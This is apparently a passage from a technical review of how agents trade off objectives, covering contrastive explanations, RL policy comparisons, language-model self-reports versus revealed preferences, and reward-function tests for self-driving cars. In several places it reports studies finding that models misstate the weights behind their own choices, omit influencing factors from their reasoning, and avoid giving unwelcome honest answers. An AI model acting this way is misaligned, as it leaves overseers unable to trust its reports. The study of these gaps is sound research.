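The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without them (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Explanations also raised participants' confidence by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. When the robot had planned with the wrong prices, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.36 times as high as when it had planned with the right ones, but participants were about equally confident.

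Odds differ from probabilities because they divide the probability that an event happens by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues write that participants with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. That can't be right, because 3.8 times any probability above 27% is more than 100%.

For a typical participant facing an unsuitable plan, the published regression coefficients give log-odds of a correct answer of 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26 without explanations and −0.26 + 1.34 = 1.08 with them. The following percentages are calculated from these coefficients, not taken from the paper.

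| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the price list | 68% | 89% |
| Doesn't suit it | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, this participant would approve 68% of the suitable plans and 56% of the unsuitable ones, which is hardly better than ignoring the price list. With explanations, those rates would be 89% and 25%.

This is a large improvement, but the task suited the method well. Participants had exact prices and a calculator, so once they saw a better alternative, they only had to add up its cost. People who have never put a price on a collision would find this harder. The control group saw no alternatives, so the experiment shows that alternatives help, but not that a contrastive sentence works better than, say, a plain table of the available routes.

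### A case where contrast did not help

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared contrastive explanations with complete ones. Participants had to predict an agent's next move in a maze using a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The complete tree always named the action, while the contrastive tree named it only where the agent differed from a player called Alice. Otherwise, the contrastive tree referred participants to Alice's rule, which they had memorised beforehand. Alice moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks the way.

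The contrastive tree never did significantly better. People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was the smaller one. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. When the contrastive tree was the smaller one, response times didn't differ significantly. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, but didn't differ significantly in any condition.

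When tested, 98% of participants recalled Alice's rule correctly, so forgetting it doesn't explain the result. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind while reading the tree took extra effort. They excluded 36 of 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the results may not apply to people who find such diagrams difficult. With 51 people left, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in accuracy.

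The two experiments used contrast for different purposes, so they don't contradict each other. Narayanan and colleagues used it to shorten an explanation by leaving out what the reader already knew. Sukkerd and colleagues used it to add information, and showed both plans on the screen. The questions also differed. People need to know an agent's rule, but not its objectives, to predict its next move, whereas they have to compare a plan with another one to judge whether it is the best available.

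A table of the delivery robot's three routes, with their times and collision probabilities, could be a complete explanation, and contrast would save the reader very little. In a building with thousands of possible routes, nobody could read such a table, and a few well-chosen alternatives would be much more useful. Neither experiment tested whether the number of routes affects how much contrast helps.

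### Letting the user choose the alternative

The user may already have an alternative in mind. For example, they might ask why an agent went up and then right instead of going right until it reached a wall and then up. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for answering such questions. The method adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the alternative actions, just large enough for the agent to prefer them. The bonus fades with distance from the current situation, so the agent eventually returns to its usual behaviour. A simulator then runs both policies, and the explanation lists the consequences that differ.

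The 82 participants in a pilot survey tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of single actions. The survey asked what people liked, and Amitai and colleagues' study showed that this can differ from what helps them understand.

A user may also ask about an alternative that involves no trade-off. The 20-minute route described earlier, for example, is both slower and riskier than the detour. If someone asks the delivery robot about that route, the answer justifies the robot's choice without revealing anything about its exchange rate. The planner avoids this problem when it searches for alternatives itself, because it offers only Pareto-optimal ones.

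*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to goals that a plan either meets or doesn't. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but cooking and the match both fall in the evening. The planner looks for the smallest sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together, here dinner and the match. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match. A language model translates the question and the answer, while a conventional planner does the reasoning. In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues had the system suggest some.

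Such answers identify a conflict but don't give the rate at which one objective is traded for the other. If a user wants a delivery within 12 minutes and a collision probability of at most 0.02, no route satisfies both, and the user has to drop one goal. If the user allows 15 minutes, the detour meets both goals and the conflict disappears, even though each route's time and risk haven't changed.

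### Do two agents differ in preference or in ability?

Sometimes the alternative is another trained agent. A company might have two driving policies, one of which keeps farther from other cars. The cautious one may put more weight on safety, or it may never have learned to overtake. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues try to separate these two explanations in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021).

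They run the first policy until it reaches a situation where the second would act differently. From there they run each policy for up to ten steps and record where it ends up. They then return to the first policy and continue. They attribute a disagreement to preference only if it meets three conditions:

- Both policies are confident in their choices, so their best action has a much higher Q-value than the others.
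- Both rate the situation where they disagree about equally highly.
- After the ten steps, each rates its own new situation about as highly as the other rates its own.

If one policy meets its objectives much less well than the other, the third condition fails, probably because that policy is less capable.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One safety-oriented policy had no weight on progress and learned to merge behind the other car. They compared it with policies whose weight on progress ranged from 1 to 4.

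| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe policy | Attributed to preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The zero at a weight of 1 is correct, because that policy also merged behind the other car, while the policies with higher weights sped up and merged in front. Gajcin and colleagues also compared pairs of policies trained on the same reward, and fully trained policies with barely trained ones. These pairs disagreed between about 1,800 and 3,000 times, and the method attributed none of the disagreements to preference. Counting disagreements would therefore have been a misleading way to measure differences in preference.

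The method depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and whether the agent's confidence meets one of them depends on the units of the reward. The method applies the softmax function to the Q-values, which turns them into shares that add up to 1, and takes the largest share as the agent's confidence. At w = 200, the delivery robot's confidence in the detour is 0.73 if the reward is measured in minutes, below the threshold of 0.8. If the reward is measured in seconds, the confidence is almost exactly 1, although the robot makes the same choices.

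The conditions also rely on each agent's estimates. The robot that wrongly believes the direct route leads to a collision 10% of the time could be confident in the detour and satisfied with the result. The method might then attribute that robot's disagreement with a better-informed robot to different preferences, even if both have w = 100.

The final explanation lists the measurements on which the two policies' outcomes differ significantly. For the merging task, the safe policy's outcomes had lower values for position, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. Readers have to work out that this means merging behind the other car, and the explanation doesn't estimate how much progress the policy gives up for safety.

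Showing people where two agents disagree can also help them choose between the agents. Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* (2021) tested video summaries of moments where two agents playing the arcade game Frogger would act differently. Participants who saw these summaries were better at picking the stronger agent than participants who saw a separate summary of each agent's important moments. Here again, participants compared two options shown on screen and chose one.

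### Which parts of the behaviour create the trade-off?

A comparison of whole policies shows what each one achieves, but not which habits are responsible. A robot might save energy by taking shorter steps or by standing still half the time. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the responsible habits by removing them from the training data. They start with an expert policy that takes a list of weights as input, choose one set of weights and proceed in five steps:

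1. Record 25 runs of the expert, with occasional random actions.
2. Cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 time steps and use a neural network to turn each piece into a list of numbers.
3. Group similar pieces into clusters.
4. Train a copy of the expert on all the pieces, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. Compare each of these further copies with the full copy on every objective.

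If leaving out a cluster improves one objective and worsens the other, the behaviour in that cluster probably contributes to the trade-off. Rajapakse and colleagues measure this with an attribution score, which is the difference between the two objectives' weighted relative changes. If both objectives worsen by similar amounts, the changes largely cancel out and the score stays low.

The clearest example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with objectives for speed and saving energy. With equal weights, the results were:

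| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 made the runner 34% better on speed and 15% worse on saving energy. Recordings of this cluster show small, slow hops, while the other clusters contain longer and faster strides. Leaving out cluster 2 had the opposite effect. (The paper's discussion section reverses the result for cluster 0, but the returns and the recordings agree.)

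The result was different for a simulated four-legged robot with separate rewards for moving along two axes. When the rewards had equal weights, leaving out one cluster reduced both returns by 13 to 14%. In that cluster the robot moved quickly along the diagonal, which serves both objectives, so the behaviour mattered for performance but not for the trade-off.

If the equal weights apply directly to the HalfCheetah returns in the table, the copy trained on all clusters scores 1,955 and the copy trained without cluster 0 scores 2,100. Removing the slow hops therefore improved the weighted total by about 7%. By that standard, the hops were a weakness in the copy rather than a tradeoff of speed for energy savings. The attribution score can't be used to tell the two apart, because it measures how far the balance moved, not whether the move was an improvement.

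The method also explains the copy rather than the expert. For a simulated swimmer with a weight of 0.25 on distance and 0.75 on saving energy, the full copy earned a distance return of 70, against 51 for the expert. This 36% gap is larger than the effect of leaving out any single cluster. The tables give only one result per policy, so they don't show how much it would change if the researchers trained the same copy again. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the gap between copy and expert, and note that the method needs more computation as the number of clusters grows, since each one requires a new copy.

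Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, estimate how the runs in the training data affect a policy. Their statistical model predicts how well the policy would perform after training on different subsets of runs. It can also represent combined effects, such as two runs that help only together. They report that their estimates had a 50% better correlation with the true effect of leaving out one run at a time than those of earlier methods. They mainly use these estimates to choose better training data, but explaining a trade-off requires estimating the same effects.

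### Different behaviour behind similar numbers

The comparisons so far have used only the plans' totals on the listed objectives, but two plans with almost the same totals can do very different things. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, illustrate this with a submarine that trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. In their version of this standard test problem, some treasures lie to the left of the starting point and others to the right. Two Pareto-optimal policies can then have similar treasure values and travel times but send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side were hostile territory that the designer had forgotten to include in the reward, the user could not detect the danger from the totals.

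Their method records 50 runs of each policy, uses a neural network to summarise each run as three numbers, and averages these numbers for each policy. Policies that behave alike should have similar averages. Two scores, both with a maximum of 1, then compare these averages with the policies' objective values. Continuity is high if policies with similar objective values also behave alike, and trustworthiness is high if policies that behave alike also have similar objective values.

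| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasures along a smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 80 policies | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper, 160 policies | 0.95 | 0.95 |

High scores can hide exceptions because they average over all the policies. Mone and colleagues therefore also plot the difference in behaviour against the difference in objective values for each pair of neighbouring policies, and look for pairs with similar values but unusually different behaviour. One such pair was policies 50 and 51 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three objectives. In the recordings, one policy lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other stays more upright and moves smoothly. In the HalfCheetah pair they examined, however, they could hardly see any difference between the policies.

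The method only selects pairs for a person to inspect. Whether abrupt movements matter depends on where the robot will work and who will be near it, and the reward function contains no information about either.

Contrastive explanations of trade-offs have the same gap. Suppose the delivery robot could choose between two detours, each taking 15 minutes with a collision probability of 0.01, and one led through a hospital ward. A sentence listing gains and losses would show no difference between them. Sukkerd and colleagues also show each plan on a map, where a user might notice the ward.

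## Asking language models how they weigh objectives

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and companies increasingly let such models make decisions. A warehouse could, for example, describe the delivery robot's three routes to a model and have it choose one. An observer can infer the model's exchange rate from its choices, as with any other agent, but can also ask it how many minutes of delay it would accept to avoid one collision. The answer is a self-report, a model's statement about how it weighs its objectives.

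One reason to ask a language model how it weighs objectives is that nobody can look up the rate. The robot's w is a number in its program, whereas a language model's trade-offs come from the text it learned from, later training on good and bad answers, and often a written specification of how it should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) finds that these specifications leave many conflicts unresolved. OpenAI's specification, for instance, includes a principle of assuming that users have good intentions and another restricting dangerous information, and the two conflict on some requests.

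A self-report is accurate if it agrees with the weights inferred from the model's own choices. If the dispatcher reports a rate of 500 minutes per collision but its choices fit a rate of 200, the report is wrong, even if 500 is a sensible rate. Researchers usually compare many weights at once by calculating a correlation, which is 1 if the reported weights rise linearly with the inferred ones and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct exchange rates, because adding 50 to every weight in an accurate report would change the ratios between weights but leave the correlation at 1.

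### Can a model report weights it learned from examples?

A model that claims to prefer high ceilings may only be repeating what most people like. To rule this out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave models preferences that common sense couldn't predict (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025). They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

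They then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. These 5,000 examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind them with the two-option version of the noisy-choice model. The estimates had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights, so the models had largely adopted the intended trade-offs.

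Plunkett and colleagues got the self-reports by asking each model to imagine making a character's decision and to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. Every choice and every report came from a separate conversation, so a model couldn't work out the weights from its previous choices.

| Correlation of reported weights with those inferred from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
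|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned weights, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights not instilled by fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The top row is the control. The original models had not been trained on the characters' choices, and their guesses about the weights were almost worthless. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something about the weights from those examples and been able to report it.

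For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. For the last two rows, they used 100 new characters whose choices the models had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what such a character would want. In these two rows, common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports, and the control doesn't rule this out. Common sense is a less likely explanation for the improvement, because the reports used in training contained random weights. The training may partly have taught the models how to use the scale.

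A report with a correlation of 0.54 still leaves large errors. Random weights between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of 58 points, which is the typical error of guessing zero every time. If the inferred weights have the same spread, the best estimate based on the model's report has a typical error of 49 points, or 39 after training. An exchange rate is a ratio of two weights, so errors of this size can easily make it several times too high or too low. The models' reports may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest, because weights inferred from 50 choices also contain errors. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best published correlation for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

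### Stored fact or observation?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that current evidence, including accurate reports, doesn't establish that a model observes its own decision process, an ability psychologists call introspection. To count as introspection, a report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent its own processing, rather than merely react to it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network passes a threshold. (Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text.) The rule might always be right without representing the network's processing as such.

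Singh and colleagues call the experiment with the 100 characters the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. They accept that it handles privileged access well, but question whether it meets the other condition. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have changed how the model chooses for Macbeth and separately stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". The model could then report accurately by retrieving the fact, without observing any decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

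In their own experiments, Singh and colleagues examined two other supposed demonstrations of introspection. In one, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the groups at least as well. When they regrouped the sentences in a way that no longer matched their meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common group.

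The other experiment copied a test by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an intervention. Singh and colleagues added trials where they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected the real interventions fairly often, but they also frequently reported an intervention in these trials. When given a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without recognizing whether someone had changed their activations. The two experiments are a reason for caution about Plunkett and colleagues' result, but they don't contradict it because neither involved trade-offs.

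The two explanations imply different reports after a model's behaviour changes. Suppose fine-tuning gives the dispatcher an exchange rate of 200 minutes per collision and stores that number as a fact. Later training on urgent orders lowers the rate to 50. A dispatcher that retrieves the stored fact may still report 200, but one that observes its decisions should report 50. A prompt that makes the dispatcher hurry could produce the same mismatch without any training. An engineer can test for the mismatch by changing the dispatcher's choices and asking for the rate again. By Singh and colleagues' standard, a report that follows every change still wouldn't prove introspection, but it could be useful to someone who only needs the exchange rate.

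A model that can give an accurate report may not volunteer one. Plunkett and colleagues distinguish what models can report when asked from what they mention in the reasoning they write before an answer, which sometimes omits factors that influenced the answer.

### Inferring a language model's trade-offs from its choices

Testing a self-report requires a good estimate from behaviour, which is in one respect easier to get for language models than for people. When a model has to answer with a single token, such as the letter of an option, it computes a score for every possible token and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the noisy-choice model. Suppose the dispatcher's scores are 2 for the detour, 1.5 for the direct route and −2 for the long way.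 The detour's score is higher than the other two by 0.5 and 4. These differences are the same log-odds that an observer of the robot needed 1,000 trips to estimate, and they again give w = 200. Researchers can read the scores directly if a model's weights are public, but otherwise they have to count its choices.

The formula describes how scores become choices but not what the scores depend on. In a simulated investment task, Buchanan and Foster found that models responded more consistently to the economic content of the options than to features that should have made no difference. The order of the options commonly affects choices. Suppose an option's score rises by 1 when it comes first. With β at 0.5, an observer who always lists the detour before the direct route sees a score difference of 1.5 and infers a rate of 267. With the opposite order, the difference is −0.5 and the inferred rate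 is 133. Averaging the two differences gives the correct rate of 200. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) lists studies in which choices also changed with the persona given to the model, its reasoning settings and how the researchers presented the task.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that looked for indifference points directly. Nine models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They were instructed to maximise points and warned that choosing 3 would cause a momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. A model that chose 2 gave up one point to avoid the pain. Without the threat of pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

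With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3, the option with the most points, when the pain was mild and mostly avoided it when the pain was severe. Each additional level of pain multiplied the odds of choosing the most points by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.20 for GPT-4o, so Claude switched more abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level. They may have given avoiding pain strict priority over points, or their indifference points may have been below the mildest pain in the test.

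These trade-offs didn't carry over to similar questions. When the prompt instead attached pleasure to choosing 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points. When the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided severe pain but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating", which no fixed exchange rate between points and pain could explain. The pain existed only as words in the prompt, and Keeling and colleagues don't claim that the models felt anything.

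*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that choices in hypothetical cases don't really reveal preferences, because the model never faces the consequences. In the study, 20 models chose between two tasks and then started the one they chose. In one experiment, the model could do a set number of items or twice as many. Some items were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

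In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues estimated how each feature of a question affected the choice, holding the other features constant, and expressed the effects in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Questions that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204 points, which means a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question about 76% of the time. Questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear lost 310 points, so a model would choose one only about 14% of the time. A model would choose a question with both features about 35% of the time, a net loss of 106 points, because the prospect of giving unwelcome news outweighed the opportunity to be helpful.

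These figures depend on labels that the models themselves assigned to the questions, and the labels agreed only moderately across models. Position also affected the choices. Between equally attractive questions, six of the 20 models would have picked the same position at least 76% of the time, so Wang and colleagues included a term for position in their estimates. Their design ensures that a choice has a consequence, but it is unclear whether having to do a tedious task matters to a model.

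Everyday requests often involve conflicting values. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests for which an assistant can't fully satisfy both. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers collected answers from 12 models to more than 300,000 such requests and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models' scores differed substantially on over 70,000 of the requests.

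Disagreement among models often pointed to a problem in the specification. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own specification. All five answers failed in 0.7% of cases where the five models largely agreed and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. Pairs of judges also disagreed on roughly 30% of verdicts, partly because they interpreted the same principles differently.

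The models' priorities varied by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. The analysis used only requests that had produced strong disagreement, so it probably exaggerates how much the models differ in ordinary use. A Claude model also identified the values in every answer, including those from other Claude models. Counting how often a model expresses a value doesn't measure how much of another value the model gave up, so it can't give an exchange rate.

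### Do models act on the priorities they state?

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug, for instance, was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients keep taking it). Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. They tested four small models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B) with and without extended reasoning.

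Freedman and Toni estimated each model's weights from its answers to 400 problems and used them to analyse 100 new ones. Multiplying an attribute's weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute gives its contribution to the choice, as in a reward difference explanation. They compared the attribute that contributed most in favour of the predicted choice with the attribute the model named.

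| Theme | Choices predicted correctly | Named attribute matched the inferred one |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 78% | 57% |
| Policy | 83% | 70% |
| Software | 80% | 56% |
| All | 80% | 61% |

When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it in at most 0.3% of their answers, so they weren't naming attributes blindly. But some of the 61% agreement could be due to chance, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the three levels were equally common, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would match the inferred one roughly half the time. The highest possible score is about 80%, because a model normally names an attribute that supports its actual choice, and this can't match the inferred attribute if the prediction was for the other option.

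Match rates varied widely around the average. With extended reasoning, GPT-5-mini named the inferred attribute in 85% of the policy problems, close to the maximum. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5-nano did so in only 37% of the software problems, which is worse than naming an attribute at random. Extended reasoning improved the match for both GPT-5 models and Qwen in every theme but lowered it for Ministral. Ministral's choices also became harder to predict, so the inferred attribute was less reliable.

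In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how they trade off objectives. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout four kinds of medical diagnosis, including heart disease and diabetes. For each patient, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate conversations, the researchers asked for the probability of illness and for the relative weights to put on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They then inferred the weights from the model's decisions and stated probabilities.

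Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for a deferral and 5 for a missed illness. The best policy is to diagnose the illness when its probability is above 50%, rule it out below 10% and defer in between. If a model follows this policy but reports that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, its report fails the test. Under the reported penalties, it should rule out the illness only below 5%, but it also does so for patients between 5% and 10%.

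Yamin and colleagues found that all the models struggled to describe the costs that best explained their decisions. These inferred costs predicted the models' actions substantially better than the costs the models stated. All the models also had trouble adopting costs that the researchers specified in the prompt, so telling the dispatcher to use 500 minutes per collision doesn't guarantee that it will.

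Asking a language model for probabilities helps separate its estimates of risk from the weight it gives each outcome, which is often impossible from its choices alone. But stated probabilities are self-reports, and may not match the ones the model acts on. If a model reports a 10% risk of illness but acts as if the risk were 20%, an observer will overestimate the weight it gives to missing an illness. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the probabilities and also added random errors to them, and report that their results didn't change significantly.

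The size of the gap between stated and revealed priorities also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model which of two values mattered more, and the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models always had to pick a side, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely, and for Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers ignored those answers, it rose to about 0.7. But when the models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

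A forced answer can make a weak preference look like a firm one. At a rate of 167 minutes per collision, the dispatcher is indifferent between the direct route and the detour, but if it has to choose, the observer will record a preference. "It depends" may also be the most accurate answer. An agent with a fixed exchange rate can't say whether time or safety matters more until it knows how many minutes and how much risk are at stake. A low correlation between two rankings of values therefore doesn't show that a model misreports its exchange rates.

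Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by including each model's stated ranking in its instructions for the dilemmas. A few small models followed their stated priorities slightly more closely, but many others, including all the Claude models, followed them less closely. The length of the ranking may be part of the reason. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the 2025 ConflictScope study by Andy Liu and others found that such instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

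## Testing the trade-offs a reward function implies

Someone who has the reward function can calculate its exchange rate before training any agent. For the delivery robot, they can read it directly from w. Most reward functions are harder to read. One for a self-driving car might add points for speed ten times a second, deduct points for leaving the lane and subtract a fixed penalty for a crash. None of these numbers alone shows how much driving outweighs a crash, so Knox and colleagues calculate and compare the returns of a few whole trips.

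### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The test first compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nobody with a stake in the outcome would prefer the crash, so the reward function should give the parked car the higher return.

If the reward is 1 point per kilometre and the trip is 10 km, the parked car gets 0 points and the car that crashes halfway gets 5 points minus the crash penalty. With a penalty of 4, crashing scores 1 point more than staying parked. Any penalty below 5 fails the test on this trip, and any penalty below 50 fails it on a 100 km trip.

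The same comparison shows a gap in the delivery robot's reward function. A robot that never leaves its dock spends no time travelling and has no collisions, so its return is 0, which is better than the detour's expected return of −17 at w = 200. The formula has worked so far only because the robot had to take one of the routes. To train a robot with this formula, a designer would have to add a penalty for an undelivered parcel, such as 60 minutes.

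Other pairs of trips can reveal other faults. Suppose a taxi's reward is proportional to its progress towards the destination. One taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both get the same average reward because they make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Designers can also start from a trip in which a trained agent did something wrong, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. They change the trip as little as possible to remove the fault, then compare the returns of the two versions. If the faulty trip has the higher return, the reward function encourages the fault.

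### From a gamble to kilometres per crash

A penalty that passes the parked-car test can still be far too small. To find the exchange rate, Knox and colleagues replace the certain crash with a gamble, in which the car completes the trip with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise. They then look for the p at which the gamble is exactly as good as staying parked:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked),

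where G is the return of a trip. This is the indifference point between driving and not driving.

In the example, suppose a crash costs 100 points. A successful trip has a return of 10, a crash halfway has a return of 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked has a return of 0. The equation becomes 10p − 95 × (1 − p) = 0, so p = 95/105, or about 0.905. The ratio p/(1 − p) is 9.5, which means 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The car also drives half a trip before each crash, so

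kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100.

Under this reward function, a car that crashes once every 100 km is exactly as good as one that never moves, and any safer car is better.

| Crash penalty | Return of a crash halfway | p | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None: even a certain crash is better than parking | – |
| 100 | −95 | 0.905 | 100 |
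| 10,000 | −9,995 | 0.9990 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | −499,995 | 0.99998 | 500,000 |

Once the penalty is large enough to pass the parked-car test, it equals the number of kilometres per crash at which driving and parking score the same, whatever the length of the trip. This is because each kilometre earns 1 point and parking earns nothing. A designer who considers driving worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once every 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of 500,000. A smaller penalty would mean accepting more crashes, even though 500,000 may look extreme next to a reward of 1.

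Knox and colleagues also suggest setting the penalty by expressing every objective in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to everyone concerned, a penalty of 500,000 is equivalent to a cost of $500,000 per average crash. A designer can compare that figure with the cost of injuries and repairs.

### Driving rewards published by 2021

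Knox and colleagues applied both tests to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten in detail and could calculate the returns for nine of those. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows three of those seven and the two that passed.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
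| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout task by Chen and others (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection task by Isele and others (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the paper's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward function gives −2,342, and the appendix's final result agrees with that figure.)

CIRL shows how a penalty can look large but have almost no effect. Its reward function subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second. A car driving at 60 km/h therefore earns 600 points per second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty. In CARLA, the penalty for a total wreck is 0.00002 points, while a metre of progress earns 1 point. Even if the penalty were a million times larger, a drive that ended in a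 crash would still have a much higher return than staying parked.

The intersection task passes the parked-car test, but its exchange rate is very low. The reward function subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 metres, and that a parked car waits until time runs out after 20 seconds. The indifference point is then p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which is about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per crash. LeTS-Drive's indifference point is 1.02 km per crash.

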